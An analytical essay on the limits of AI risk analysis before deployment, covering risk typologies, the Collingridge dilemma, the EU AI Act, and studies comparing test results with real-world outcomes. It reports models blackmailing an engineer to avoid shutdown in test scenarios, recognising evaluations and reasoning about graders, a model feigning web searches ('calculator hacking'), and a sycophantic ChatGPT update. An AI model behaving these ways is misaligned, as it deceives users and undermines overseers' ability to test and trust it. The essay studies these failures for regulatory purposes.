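A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recount an example from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build extra power stations as a precaution. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity, and demand grows as forecast. The planners seem to have been right, although a different plan might have led to a different level of demand.

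How people adapt to an AI system is better evidence than its context that analysis before deployment is incomplete, because their responses can't be observed before launch. A small trial helps, but people may behave differently once everyone knows about the system. The direction of a response is often easy to predict, for instance that some firms will try to stay just below a threshold. Paz therefore goes too far in calling simple models of cause and effect "categorically inappropriate" for systems to which people adapt. Paz also recommends simulating how people will adapt to a rule before adopting it, which would be pointless if nobody could foresee any of their responses.

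### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A bank with records of many similar borrowers can measure the probability that the next one will default, but not the probability that parliament will cancel a class of debts next year. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, adds unknown unknowns, where nobody is aware that a technology might do harm.

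Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is disputed, since on Kaplan and Garrick's account an analyst can attach a probability to any event. But being able to assign a probability doesn't make it useful to a regulator. If one expert puts the chance of a debt cancellation at 1% and another at 20%, no record may exist to show that either is wrong. Whether a bank complied with a law that allowed only risks below 5% would then depend on which expert it had hired. A complete analysis needs a bound that the analyst can defend, which nobody has for some events.

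Andy Stirling, who co-wrote the paper on Collingridge, has proposed a finer scheme. It divides incomplete knowledge into four kinds, according to how well people know what may happen and how well they know how likely it is. The four kinds are shown here with examples from lending.

| Kind | Knowledge of outcomes | Knowledge of likelihood | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Good | Good | Defaults among applicants who resemble past borrowers |
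| Uncertainty | Good | Poor | Defaults in a type of recession that the records don't cover |
| Ambiguity | People disagree about which outcomes matter or what they mean | Good | A known gap in approval rates that some call unfair and others don't |
| Ignorance | Poor | Poor | A harm that nobody has thought of |

More data can turn some uncertainty into risk, but it won't resolve ambiguity, because people can agree on every figure and still disagree about what is fair. Under ignorance, analysts don't know which data to collect, so it makes more sense to watch for surprises and keep alternatives open.

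Treating all four as risk can lead analysts to drop whatever they can't quantify. Kaminski cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber's example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not put numbers on them. That danger was easy to identify, so the omission came from the method.

The most general argument that a risk analysis is incomplete is that analysts don't know about every risk. This argument gives little guidance because it doesn't show how much is missing in any particular case. The alternatives also have unlisted risks, as Kaplan and Garrick replied to critics of nuclear reactors.

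### Value judgements inside an estimate

Ambiguity matters a great deal for AI because the laws in question cover damage to people's rights, dignity and democratic institutions as well as physical injury. Someone has to decide what counts as such damage before anyone can estimate it.

Technical estimates can hide political decisions. Kaminski describes how American regulators dealt with substances in food that might cause cancer. To derive a safe level for humans from animal results, they settled on a conversion factor of one hundred. The factor looked scientific, but it was partly a decision about how cautious to be. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this practice the "science charade". It makes a political choice hard for outsiders to see or challenge. It can also cause long delays, as experts search for a technical answer that does not exist.

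Whether an AI lending model is fair can depend on how fairness is measured. Suppose two grops each contain 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 in the first group and 200 in the second would default. A perfect model would refuse exactly those people, approving 900 applicants from the first group and 800 from the second. It would be fair by a measure that compares error rates but unfair by one that compares approval rates. To equalise the approvals, the bank would have to refuse 100 reliable borrowers in the first group, lend to 100 people in the second who would default, or do some of both. No further data can show which measure is right. Orwat and colleagues argue that choosing a measure means choosing a conception of justice, often on behalf of a whole society.

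Reporting an average involves a similar choice. An overall error rate of 5% can mean 3% for nine applicants in ten and 23% for the rest. An analyst who reports only the average has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the difference doesn't matter.

A measure of privacy may capture only part of the right. Some common measures treat privacy as anonymity or secrecy, but German constitutional law also protects people's freedom to develop their own identity and to take part in politics without being intimidated by unseen uses of their data. A system could score well on anonymity and still damage these freedoms. Orwat and colleagues warn that people may ignore whatever the measure leaves out.

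Some objections apply to a system even when it makes no errors. In an early European case on automated credit decisions, Finland's equality tribunal prohibited the use of characteristics protected by discrimination law. As Orwat and colleagues report, it also criticised judging one person's creditworthiness from statistics about other people. A more accurate model would not resolve this second objection, which concerns the method of judging people.

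Ebers, like Orwat and colleagues, objects that violations of rights can't be graded from trivial to serious. On this view, an act either violates a right or doesn't, and a fairness target that allows a few per cent of errors may allow discrimination against people. This is a fair objection to trading rights away for efficiency, but a bank can still estimate how often its model will discriminate unlawfully, even if each decision is either lawful or unlawful. Courts also allow necessary and proportionate limits on many rights, although human dignity has stronger protection.

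The argument from values differs from the others in showing that a risk analysis needs value judgements as well as evidence. A parliament could make many of these judgements openly before any system is launched, but Orwat and colleagues complain that the draft AI Act left many of them to providers and standards bodies. Some would still need revision later. For example, software that can infer a person's emotional state from ordinary posts may upset a balance between business and privacy that people accepted when companies could learn much less.

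### Collingridge's dilemma

To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that these two conditions rarely hold together. In the central passage, which Croy quotes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), Collingridge wrote that early on, when a technology can be controlled, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

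Collingridge gave the example of the car, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the later problems with air pollution and leaded petrol. Change is difficult now that those problems are plain.

Both halves of the dilemma arise from the way a technology spreads. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that its effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it widely and make it part of economic life. Meanwhile, other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing many others. Collingridge called this entrenchment. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers can't return to human decisions in the week its model fails. O'Brien and colleagues expect the same difficulty with advanced AI models, because customers will come to rely on them. They recommend that developers keep control over access, so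 they can block certain users, restrict some functions or shut a model down. Developers largely can't enforce such measures once they have published the model itself for others to download.

Since prediction is unreliable, Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it. Genus and Stirling list features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technologies, including long lead times, large units, heavy investment and dependence on special infrastructure. An analyst can look for these features without knowing what will go wrong.

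Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution that they didn't expect. The mistakes to be corrected might also turn out to be trivial. And if people knew nothing about the future, they would have no reason to prefer the correctable option. Croy concludes that Collingridge's advice requires some ability to predict, which people usually have. The effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars. Croy proposes, more modestly, that at least some of the options under development should be correctable.

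Croy is right that the case for correctability can't rest on total ignorance. But a lawmaker often needs to know only that a serious harm is plausible, not which one will occur, and that the means of correcting it are cheap by comparison. The means to restrict access to software that runs on the provider's own servers are probably cheap. Keeping a full staff of loan officers in reserve would cost far more, so Croy's objection is strong in that case.

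If lawmakers wait for a harm to appear before they start drafting legal powers, the technology will become entrenched while they work. This is a reason to decide earlier who may order a correction, though it doesn't show which powers they need. The dilemma is also a reason to invest in analysis before launch, when changes are easiest to make and findings are therefore especially valuable.

### The duty to foresee what is reasonable

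The best defence of risk analysis before deployment is that the law doesn't require it to be complete. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify only known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains that a risk is reasonably foreseeable if a reasonable provider ought to predict it, given current knowledge of human behaviour and of the setting. This test resembles the one for negligence, but it applies before anyone is harmed.

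The duty extends to foreseeable misuse, so it covers part of the risks raised in the arguments from context and adaptation. The provider of a diagnostic tool has to consider that doctors may not follow the instructions. A busy doctor may trust the tool too much, or use it on patients it was not intended for. The provider can respond by changing the design, limiting use or adding a warning, and need not retrain the model for every possible misuse.

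The Act requires providers to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level, not to eliminate it. Teichmann reads this as a duty to keep reducing the risk until the burden of going further would grossly outweigh the benefit. The standard rises as methods improve. If nobody knows how to remove a certain bias, some of it may be acceptable until a practical remedy exists.

Ebers bases a similar defence on proportionality, the principle that a legal burden should not exceed what its purpose requires. Ebers reads the Act as an attempt to balance risk reduction against the costs of regulation and the benefits of AI, but criticises it for not weighing those benefits explicitly. A technology industry association supported the research, which is relevant to its warnings about overregulation. Ebers also accepts that nobody can reliably assess a new AI system's risks and benefits in advance, but concludes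 that risk-based regulation should continue, with regulators and providers monitoring systems throughout their lives and correcting earlier judgements.

An incomplete analysis can still keep a bad system off the market. An assessor can reject a credit model after finding one unacceptable risk, but would need a full list of risks to declare the model free of unacceptable ones. Early checks are especially important because people often can't detect the harm themselves. Orwat and colleagues point out that a refused applicant may not know which criteria the model used or how it treated others, and so can't easily prove discrimination. An authority that waited for complaints would miss many such cases.

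The written record is still a useful yardstick even when providers assess themselves, though Kaminski considers self-assessment much weaker than a licence or an outside check. The record may also reduce hindsight bias. Many harms look foreseeable after they happen, but a dated document shows what the provider had considered at the time.

This defence shows that incomplete analysis can still be useful. But the analysis will still miss some risks, because "reasonably foreseeable" covers only what a provider can fairly be expected to know. A borrower who loses a home through an unforeseeable fault is harmed just as much when the provider has met its duty. The test also leaves value judgements open. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical limits for bias or intrusion on privacy, and expects regulators and standards bodies to work out acceptable levels over time. That may be practical,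 but it lets technical experts make the kind of choice that Kaminski, like Orwat and colleagues, wants made in public.

The drafters of the Act seem to have expected the first analysis to miss some risks. According to Kaminski's summary, even the 2021 draft required providers to evaluate further risks revealed by post-market monitoring.

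## Experiments on whether tests predict later behaviour

Researchers can partly measure how much an analysis before launch misses. They can rerun a test with one condition changed to see whether the result still holds, or record a forecast before a release and compare it with what happens afterwards. Experiments so far suggest that tests can predict a chatbot's ordinary behaviour fairly well, but do worse when the tools, the situation or the people using the model change.

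### Right once and right every time

A bank that uses a language model to read payslips needs to know whether a model that reads one correctly in a test will do so again tomorrow, with a slightly different layout. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 language models. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 families of four, and questions in the same family differed only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

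Single-try accuracy is the share of these answers that were right. The consistency score is stricter: it is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. If a model got a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, drawn at random, are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A model that was right five times out of six has an accuracy of 83% on that question, but a chance of only 5/15, or 33%, of being right four times. Multiplying the chances for the four questions gives the score for the family.

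The five best models had single-try accuracies of 96% to 98%, but their consistency scores averaged 86%, and the highest was 92%. If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would score about 61% for consistency, since 0.97¹⁶ is about 0.61. The leading models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries and half from questions that it sometimes got right, and asking each question only once can't distinguish between these.

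Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in accuracy on single tries and 29.4 points behind in consistency. A bank that chose between them by accuracy alone could badly underestimate how much their performance would differ in a process with many steps.

These scores don't predict how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more reliable than the models. Human volunteers answered 91% of the original questions, one from each family, correctly, but the researchers didn't require them to be right 16 times. The study mainly supports better testing, since a developer can easily repeat a question before launch.

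The same paper also reports that, across 19 types of task, models tended to do better on the ones that people found harder (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, where the models were weak. An analyst who lists risks by imagining which tasks a human clerk would find difficult may therefore miss the model's actual weaknesses.

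### More effort, better tools and more skilful users

O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a released model could gain new abilities through better prompts and new tools quickly, compared with the months it takes to build a new model. Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating misuse still immature for systems whose abilities depend on prompts and tools.

Kelly and colleagues recently measured how much a language model's consistency can depend on one setting, the amount of reasoning it does before it answers. Many models let the user choose this amount. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 29 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) of reasoning and scored 63% for consistency. At high effort, it wrote 6,616 tokens and scored 81%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 35% at low effort to 68% at the maximum. The benefit depended on the task. For Gemini 4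 Carbon, high effort raised consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, extra effort made almost no difference overall.

A provider that tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 only at low effort would therefore have a poor idea of what a customer could do with it. The provider can easily avoid this mistake, because it knows about the setting and can test the model at maximum effort, but it is much harder to allow for a technique that nobody has invented yet. The study doesn't measure the effect of such techniques, or of tools, which the models did not have.

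Indirect evidence also suggests that users leave some of a model's ability unused. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models often did better alone than the novices did with them. With practice or a better interface, people might achieve more with the same model, so a test with today's users may underestimate what later users can do.

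### Training to the test

New tools can change a model's conduct as well as its abilities. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people used mostly for chat, but it did not prepare the new ones to act through tools (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*).

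Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied how to correct this. Their test put a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such scenarios.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of situations.

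The researchers then tried examples in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These were much less like the test, since nothing tempted the AI to misbehave. They improved the test score by the same amount with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audit. Two models with nearly the same test score could therefore differ considerably elsewhere.

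Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. The company had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases similar to the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on cases similar to the test.

The experiments cover one company's models, and the audit is itself a collection of artificial tests, so they show how training carries over from one test to another but not how it carries over to real use. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even a rate of zero on their current tests would not guarantee safety in every situation. The experiments still give a supervisor good reason to ask what a developer trained its model on before giving much weight to a low score. They are also a reason to keep some tests secret, as Kelly and colleagues did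 when they published 112 of their questions and held back the other 432.

### Models that recognise a test

A developer who keeps a test out of the training data may still get a misleading result if the model can tell that the situation isn't real. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

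A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice it unprompted, or may notice and behave no differently. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning. In tests for scheming and for cheating, the model wrote that it was under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone was overseeing or grading it, a broader category, in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. According to the researchers' automated judge, such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in realistic simulations. The search may miss some cases where the model recognised a test, because a model need not write down everything that influences its answer.

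A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a faulty model misbehaves in one in ten of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises no tests, it has about a 4% chance of passing 30 in a row, so a clean run is good evidence that a model doesn't have the fault. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance rises to about 74%, and a clean run is weak evidence. If it recognises them all, it will pass every time, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Nobody knows how many real models behave like this, but a supervisor can't assume that none do.

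A failed test is usually more informative than a pass, because a model that hid its faults during tests would also pass. But artificial situations can make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude sometimes treated their scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs tend to in fiction. It misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. If they are right, some of the misbehaviour occurred because the scenarios resembled fiction, and Claude would misbehave less often in ordinary work.

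### Forecasts checked against real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to avoid artificial situations by reusing real ones. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer.
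3. Have another model count various kinds of misbehaviour in these answers. The resulting rates are the forecast.
4. After the release, count misbehaviour in the new model's real conversations in the same way, and compare.

They applied it to four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. The new model rarely treated the reused conversations as tests. On all three measures of how often it did so, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

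In 84% of cases where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI also tests its models on difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For the kinds of misbehaviour these prompts cover, the new method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts, which is barely better than chance. This is strong evidence that a measurement before release can predict behaviour afterwards, and that an ordinary sample of use can predict ordinary behaviour better than a collection of hard cases.

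Predicting the actual rates was harder. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates, and the two correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so a forecaster with no skill could also achieve a high correlation. A better comparison is with the guess that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the new method beat this guess on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better overall. Eleven of the 20 rates changed by at least half, and the method beat the guess on 8 of these, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers most need a forecast when behaviour changes, so this result is better than the overall score suggests, although nobody knows for certain before a release which rates will change.

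The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4 and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of this error came from technical differences between the simulation and the live service. If the simulation had matched the service perfectly, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues think better engineering can remove much of the problem, but say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

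Calculator hacking also provides some evidence that analysts can discover unlisted faults before launch by examining realistic behaviour. It first appeared in an earlier model, GPT-5.1. The researchers later simulated that model's release, ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour, and found calculator hacking. However, this is only one success, achieved in hindsight, with a fairly common fault. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

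The study has other limits. OpenAI staff assessed OpenAI's models, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without looking at the outcomes, but they used a version of the method updated after the release. They analysed the other releases in retrospect. The main data exclude business customers and conversations with attached files. The researchers counted misbehaviour in the model's answers but did not measure its effects on users. Still, OpenAI reports that it has already used the method's findings when deciding on safeguards and releases.

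Even a good forecast can go out of date. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions and other settings during these periods, so changes in users' habits may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a supervisor who relied on the rate at launch would miss much of the variation.

Few outsiders can repeat such a study, because AI companies keep their users' conversations private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. They had five OpenAI models write new answers for about 100,000 of these conversations. The rates of misbehaviour were typically within a factor of about three of those in real use, and 95%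 were within a factor of 11, even though the conversations were two or three years old.

The old WildChat conversations were much less useful for predicting agent-related faults, such as lying about using a tool. For six such categories, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it includes few situations where these faults arise. An authority could use public data for a rough check of a chatbot, but would probably need recent records from the provider to check an agent.

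Simulating an agent is also technically difficult. The new model may take actions that the old one did not, and developers can't safely let it try them on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' replies. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's programming agent. Another model then had to pick out the real version of a task from a pair containing one real and one simulated version. At first it chose the simulation 11.6% of the time. When the imitator could consult the original record, the relevant code and past replies from tools, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The researchers have not shown, however, that these simulations accurately forecast an agent's behaviour after release.

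### From a model's answers to human actions

Correctly forecasting a model's answers is not enough to predict what people will manage to do with them. One of the most serious fears about language models is that they could help people with little training make biological weapons. Developers have mostly studied this risk with on-screen questions and tasks, on which the models do very well.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. The main measure was how many participants completed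 a core sequence of three tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the sequence. In a companion survey, biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without. They had expected the models to provide a large benefit, but the trial did not show one.

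Tests can overstate a danger as well as miss it. Zhang found large gains for novices in on-screen tests, and a regulator who took those gains as a measure of practical ability would have expected far more success in the laboratory than novices achieved. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may be unable to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question, and that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

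The trial doesn't show that the models made no difference, because only nine people completed the sequence. The result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the task of growing cells, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they chose after seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

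The trial also tested only part of the danger, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker might have more practice with language models, more time or better software than the participants. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Trials like this are better evidence about human actions than any set of questions, but they take time. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the eight weeks, and the participants began using them partway through. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models the participants had used for most of the trial were no longer the newest. A regulator who waited for evidence of this quality before every release would delay each model by months. One who allowed the release in the meantime would need a way to act on the results later.

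## Harms found only after deployment

Records of systems in use show how often serious problems appear after pre-deployment checks. Investigators can also judge in hindsight whether an ordinary analysis would have found a failure before launch. In most of the best-documented cases it would have, so these cases are weaker evidence than they first seem for the claim that no analysis can be complete.

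### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine has some of the best figures, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes both a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised and a database of recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the two in November 2024. Of 950 devices, 60 (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. There were 182 recalls in total, and 79 of them (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all devices that took the same route to market. Many of the devices were still new, so 6.3% understates the eventual share. The researchers estimate that 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five.

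Nearly all the devices had entered the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, under which a maker must show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but need not test it on patients first. As *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out, the older product may also have had little testing, so gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next.

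Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Better testing would probably have prevented some of these recalls, since 109 of the 182 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, which a trial on patients can reveal. But companies that publish a clinical study may also be more careful in other ways. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which Lee and colleagues think may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Alternatively, these companies may sell more units, so more users find the faults.

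A later study makes the link with testing look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, a median of 15 months after authorisation. Recalls affected 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose public documents did not show whether one had been done. The gap narrowed when the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study (plausible range 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%). These ranges largely overlap.

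Ren and colleagues also looked at reports on the devices from users and makers. Among the 43 devices later recalled, the most common problem, found in 12, was that people had not used the device as its maker expected. Testing the software on stored images would not have revealed this.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm from AI. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware, and some recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards that may have been unrelated to a learned model. A maker may also correct a fault before it hurts anyone.

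### Medicines as a yardstick

New medicines usually go through clinical trials before approval, but some serious risks are found only afterwards. Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% of them had a safety event after approval, over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label), 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals.

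Most of the trials behind these approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and followed them for six months or less (Medical Xpress, *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval*, 2017). By the rule of three, a side effect that none of 1,000 patients suffers could still affect as many as 3,000 in a million users. A side effect that takes a year to develop can't appear in a six-month trial. Analysts know before approval that such effects may exist, but often not which ones. Trials large and long enough to find them would delay the medicine for everyone outside them.

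Medicines approved through the FDA's accelerated route had more safety events. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 such cancer drugs (69%) from 2011 to 2020 had a later safety action, the first typically after 2.2 years. This figure includes ordinary new warnings on the label, so it isn't comparable with Downing's 32%. Only two of the 52 drugs left the market for safety reasons. In both studies, the FDA mostly responded with warnings. If its only powers had been approval and withdrawal, it would often have had to choose between ignoring a new risk and removing a useful drug.

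Downing's team followed products for much longer and counted warnings as well as withdrawals, so the gap between 6% and 32% does not show that AI devices are safer than medicines. A low rate can also mean that few people are looking for harms. The figures cover only products that reached the market. They leave out every dangerous drug that a trial stopped, so they do not show that trials fail.

### The Epic sepsis model

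Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, and hospital staff often find it hard to recognise in time. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that reads patients' records and warns staff about those likely to develop sepsis. In Epic's own studies at three sites, the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 for ranking patients by risk, where guessing would score 0.5. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals commonly install such tools without first checking them on their own patients.

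In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on more than 38,000 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Its ranking score was 0.63. It flagged nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. An alert is most useful when doctors have not treated a patient promptly, but only 7% of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the model and not treated promptly.

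Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* why their figures differed from Epic's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so if a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the patient's score could then rise. That rise could be counted as a correct prediction, even though the doctor learned nothing from it. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted.

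Epic, which Singh did not accuse of miscalculating, had measured how well its model agreed with what clinicians recognised and billed for, whereas hospitals wanted to know about patients whom clinicians had overlooked. A formal proof has the same defect if it proves a property other than the one that matters.

Hospitals outside Michigan also had poor results with the model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside results covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an average ranking score of 0.65. Scores varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according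 to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Because of this variation, a single figure from Epic could not have predicted how well the model would work at each hospital.

The hospitals could have found this out themselves, however. The Michigan researchers needed only existing records, and any large hospital could have run the model silently for a few months before letting it alert anyone. The hospitals lacked a definition of sepsis that didn't depend on the doctors' own response, and somebody with the duty or curiosity to apply it. About three years passed between the model's release and the Michigan paper.

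Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, using predictions made in real time. Its ranking scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so the company's figures were a fair guide this time. But when alerts were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The score threshold that achieved this varied from 14 to 37 between sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

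In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, even though its fault had been published and a better model was on offer.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it gave people pleasing answers even when it should have disagreed. It flattered them and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Users reported that it supported outright delusions (VentureBeat, 2025).

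OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the company's checks. Staff ran standard tests of mathematics, programming and chat. They also tested whether the model would help with malicious requests or answer poorly in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. Experienced employees talked with the model to assess its behaviour, and a small group of users tried it in a comparison with the old one. The standard test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some employees felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response.

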